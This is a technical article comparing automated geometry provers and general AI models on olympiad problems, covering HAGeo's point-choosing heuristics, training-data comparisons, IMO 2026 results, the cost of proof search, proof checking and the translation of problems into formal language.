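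The remaining heuristics look for midpoints and reflections that fall on an existing line or circle, and for intersections of lines and circles that fall on another one. HAGeo also adds some random constructions.

In each attempt, HAGeo picks points from this list at random, for up to six rounds, and runs the engine on the result. It makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem on a 64-core machine without a graphics card. Each run is limited to 60 seconds, so a problem takes at most 64 minutes.

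So many attempts are possible because the engine is fast. On IMO-AG-30, it took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's engine on the same machine. Duan and colleagues describe this as a roughly 20-fold speedup and attribute it to more efficient rules and better code.

The engine's score of 15 out of 30 rises to 25 with random points and to 28 with the heuristics.

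### What random points reveal about the test

IMO-AG-30 is a poor test of how well a program chooses its points, because random points do so well on it. HAGeo-409 separates the methods better because it includes more hard problems. The table gives the number solved at each level of difficulty, from 1 (easy) to 7 (hard). The figures in brackets are the attempts per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random (2,048) | Random (8,192) | HAGeo (2,048) | HAGeo (8,192) |
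|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 128 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 218 | 263 | 287 |

Guidance helped more than extra attempts did. Quadrupling the number of random attempts solved only 14 more problems, while switching to the heuristics solved 59 more with no extra attempts. The heuristics helped most on problems of moderate difficulty. Between levels 4 and 5, they more than doubled the random score, from 13 to 29, but on the easiest problems they raised it by only about a tenth.

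But this guidance came from a short list of handwritten rules. AlphaGeometry's trained model did worse than random points overall, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. The random-point method used HAGeo's engine, which is faster and can handle two names for one point. AlphaGeometry also ran with a much smaller search than in its original test. To isolate the language model's contribution, someone would have to run it with HAGeo's engine.

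The best argument for neural models is that TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems, while HAGeo missed two. The difference is small, and a policy model alone does not account for it, because TongGeometry without its value model and AlphaGeometry2 with a single search tree also solved only 28.

Harder problems leave more room for a trained model to help. Even with 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 HAGeo-409 problems rated 5 or above. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 unused IMO proposals, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the problems differ, and Duan and colleagues tested only the original AlphaGeometry on HAGeo-409. Running TongGeometry or AlphaGeometry2 on that set would better test whether a trained model helps than another perfect score on IMO-AG-30.

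Efficiency is another argument for trained models. Five rounds of TongGeometry's search need about 320 runs of the engine, while HAGeo's limit is 4,096. A model that finds the right points in a tenth as many runs is useful when the engine is slow, but this advantage shrinks as engines get faster.

### Learning from fewer problems

Two later systems show that a model can learn to choose points from far fewer examples than TongGeometry used.

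In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters on 100,000 synthetic problems, using eight Nvidia H100 cards. Their rule engine, Euclidea, solved 16 problems in IMO-AG-30 by itself, and adding the trained model raised this to 22. On JGEX-AG-231, an easier set of 231 textbook and contest problems, the engine solved 207 and the full system 223. AlphaGeometry solved 228 of the 231 with a thousand times as much training data.

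Li and colleagues also asked two general language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest points for the same engine. Each reached only 17 out of 30, one more than the engine alone, so training on geometry problems made a real difference. Yet Duan and colleagues reached 25 with random points and an engine that solved one problem fewer than theirs by itself. Li and colleagues' search can try up to 9,248 diagrams per problem, but a slower engine may not get through them all in the 90 minutes allowed. Their comparison doesn't include random points as a baseline, which would have shown how much the model had learned.

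Besides olympiad problems, Euclidea is meant for school-level calculation problems, and it solved 595 of 601. It can calculate the sizes of angles because it uses ordinary angles instead of full angles.

InternGeometry needed even less geometry data. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an agent, a language model that works in a loop with a rule engine. The model proposes an auxiliary construction or an intermediate claim, the engine checks it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. TongGeometry's policy model also works step by step, but it suggests only drawing actions, not intermediate claims.

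The team trained InternGeometry by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and gradually made the practice problems more complex. After training on 13,000 examples, the agent solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2.

The small number of examples is a little misleading because InternGeometry started from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics. That model is about 25 times larger than TongGeometry's policy model. At 16-bit precision, its parameters alone take 64 GB, so it would not fit on TongGeometry's 24 GB graphics card.

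| Solver | What chooses the points | Geometry training data | Of 30 | Of 50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TongGeometry | Policy and value models | 70.7 million figures | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 300 million theorems | 30 | 42 |
| HAGeo | Numerical heuristics | none | 28 | – |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | Chance | none | 25 | – |
| Euclid-Omni | One language model | 100,000 problems | 22 | – |
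| InternGeometry | A language model agent | 13,000 examples | – | 44 |

The amount of training data explains little of this ranking. The engine, the search and the model's earlier training seem to matter at least as much.

The drawing language can also guide a search, as the composite actions in ByteDance's Seed-Geometry show. *Seed-Prover* describes one that constructs the isogonal conjugate of a point P in triangle ABC. This is the point where the lines AP, BP and CP meet after being reflected in the bisectors of the angles at A, B and C. Like HAGeo's heuristics, such an action needs no training to make a special point easier to reach.

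ByteDance used Seed-Geometry at the 2025 olympiad, alongside a separate prover for the other subjects. *Aristotle*, the paper on Harmonic's prover, notes that both companies each used a specialised geometry system that year and reached gold-medal level. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same level with general models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

### General-purpose models in 2026

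A year later, general-purpose models solved every problem on the exam. The two Chinese models with perfect scores at IMO 2026 were Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished. RedNote said that the rules barred human intervention and that the organisers received the solutions for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

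Other models did as well outside the official process. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five general models on the same six problems, with no credit for a proof that left an essential step unproved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed all six. AutoFyn, a program that organises a model's work on long tasks, raised the score of a weaker model, GLM 5.2, to 32.0 points, from 20.7 with its usual coding agent. The model was the same in both cases, so the way a program organises the attempts also matters for general-purpose systems.

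A perfect score has to include geometry, because Problem 2 was a geometry problem. In a triangle ABC, M and N are the midpoints of AB and AC. K lies inside triangle BMC, and L lies inside triangle BNC. Their positions satisfy three conditions:

- ∠KBA = ∠ACL
- ∠LBK = ∠LNC
- ∠LCK = ∠BMK

K also lies inside the angle LBA, and L inside the angle ACK. O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L, and the task is to prove that OM = ON.

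The solution in Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) relies heavily on auxiliary points. It begins with X, where BK meets AC, and Y, where CL meets AB. Each of the three angle conditions then becomes a statement about a circle:

1. The first condition puts B, C, X and Y on one circle. Since MN is parallel to BC, the points M, N, X and Y also lie on a circle.
2. The second condition puts B, L, N and X on a circle.
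3. The third puts C, K, M and Y on a circle.

The proof then adds E and F, the midpoints of BY and CX. Using four more points, it shows that A, E, F, K and L lie on one circle, so O is the circle's centre.

The rest of the proof uses the power of a point. If a line through M meets the circle with center O and radius r at two points, the product of their distances from M, with suitable signs, is called the power of M. It equals OM² − r² for every such line. The line AB meets the circle at A and E, and ME is half of AY, so the power of M has size ½ × AM × AY. Similarly, the power of N has size ½ × AN × AX. The circle through M, N, X and Y gives AM × AY = AN × AX. The two powers are therefore equal, so OM = ON.

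This proof adds eight points. A small prover that chooses them one at a time could easily choose the wrong ones, because X and Y don't help prove anything about O until several others have been added. Another proof may need fewer points, as was the case for Problem 6 of 2008.

### What an ordinary-language proof costs

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry at IMO 2026 and gives an unusually detailed account of its cost. The system used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, with no geometry engine or other tools. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, and official graders gave its proof of Problem 2 full marks.

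The system searches among complete proofs. It writes 384 attempts, and two of the models judge each one 16 times in total. If no attempt gets a perfect score in all 16 judgments, the system takes up to 16 of the best and uses the criticisms to write 192 revised versions. It repeats this for up to eight rounds. The judging models work much like TongGeometry's value model, since their scores determine which partial successes the search develops further.

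Problem 2, the geometry problem, took two rounds. By the time the proof was ready, the system had generated 227 million tokens and used 479 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 data-centre chips. The other three problems it solved took 131 hours in total.

TongGeometry needed at most 38 minutes on one consumer graphics card for any problem in IMO-AG-30. Nvidia's system used about 750 times as many hours on Problem 2, on much more powerful chips. The problems are different, so this comparison is rough. AlphaGeometry2 is a closer comparison on time, since it solved the IMO 2025 geometry problem in 20 seconds from the ordinary-language statement. However, Nvidia's system also solved problems in other subjects, which none of these geometry provers can take as input.

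### Checking a proof

A reader who trusts TongGeometry's rules and code has little to check beyond the facts a proof takes from the figure. A proof in ordinary language has no such guarantee, so a person or another model has to check it.

Moshkov and colleagues tested how reliable their models were as judges by comparing their decisions on 300 proofs from the development problems with those of a jury of three other companies' models. The judges were very strict, rejecting 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct and accepting only 1.1% of those it considered flawed. Of the 25 proofs they accepted, 23 received full marks from the jury and one lost a point for a small omission. The last had received a perfect score in all 16 judgments, but the jury gave it zero because it relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample disproved its answer.

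At the contest, the judges and the separate jury also gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, so each group's scores suggested a total of about 32 points. The official graders gave each of these proofs one point.

A proof checker such as Lean can remove much of this doubt. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that translated its IMO 2026 solutions into Lean, which then checked them. Another model compared the formal proof with the original problem and the written solution, because Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Duan and colleagues say that Lean is less effective for geometry than for other subjects, which is one reason specialised geometry engines have lasted.

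### Translating the problem

A general-purpose model has one great practical advantage: it reads the problem as the contest printed it, while someone has to translate the problem for TongGeometry. A general model could also do this translation and leave the search to a small prover, which takes little compute.

*NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models translate 48 English geometry problems into AlphaGeometry's language. With only a description of the language and some rules for using it, GPT-5.4 produced a working translation for 75% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 for 62.5%. Given 54 worked examples, Gemini 3.1 improved to 83.3% and GPT-5.4 to 79.2%. The best open model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, went from 12.5% to 45.8%.

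Many failures were grammatical errors. A model might give two points to a command that needs three, or use a point to define itself. Other failures changed the geometry. One translation specified a triangle with its right angle at A but made the goal to prove that the right angle was at B.

These percentages may overstate how many translations were faithful, because Xiao and colleagues counted a translation as successful if AlphaGeometry accepted and ran it. A translation of the base-angle theorem that asked for a proof of AB = AC, which is the hypothesis, would count as a success even though the program would only be proving a given fact. The 48 problems also come from a fairly easy collection, and the selection left out problems that ran slowly. But newer models may well translate better than the ones tested.

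Chervonyi and colleagues had a similar success rate on real olympiad problems. They asked Gemini to translate each problem into AlphaGeometry2's language five times and then combine the results into one translation. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express, so a prover that relied on these translations could solve at most three quarters of them.

Problem 2 of 2026 would be awkward for a translator because its conditions define K and L in terms of each other. TongGeometry draws one object at a time, so it cannot place K by a rule that mentions L and then place L by a rule that mentions K. Evan Chen's circles suggest a way around this:

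1. Choose X on AC.
2. Mark Y where the circle through B, C and X meets AB again.
3. Mark K where BX meets the circle through C, M and Y.
4. Mark L where CY meets the circle through B, N and X.

Each of the last two steps gives two intersection points, and the translator has to pick the one inside the correct triangle. The figure then satisfies all three angle conditions. It also contains X and Y, so the translator has already found the first two auxiliary points of the proof.

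AlphaGeometry2 can avoid this rearrangement. It starts with rough positions for all the points and adjusts their coordinates until every condition holds at once. In a test on 44 IMO problems, this method found a figure for 43 of them within an hour.
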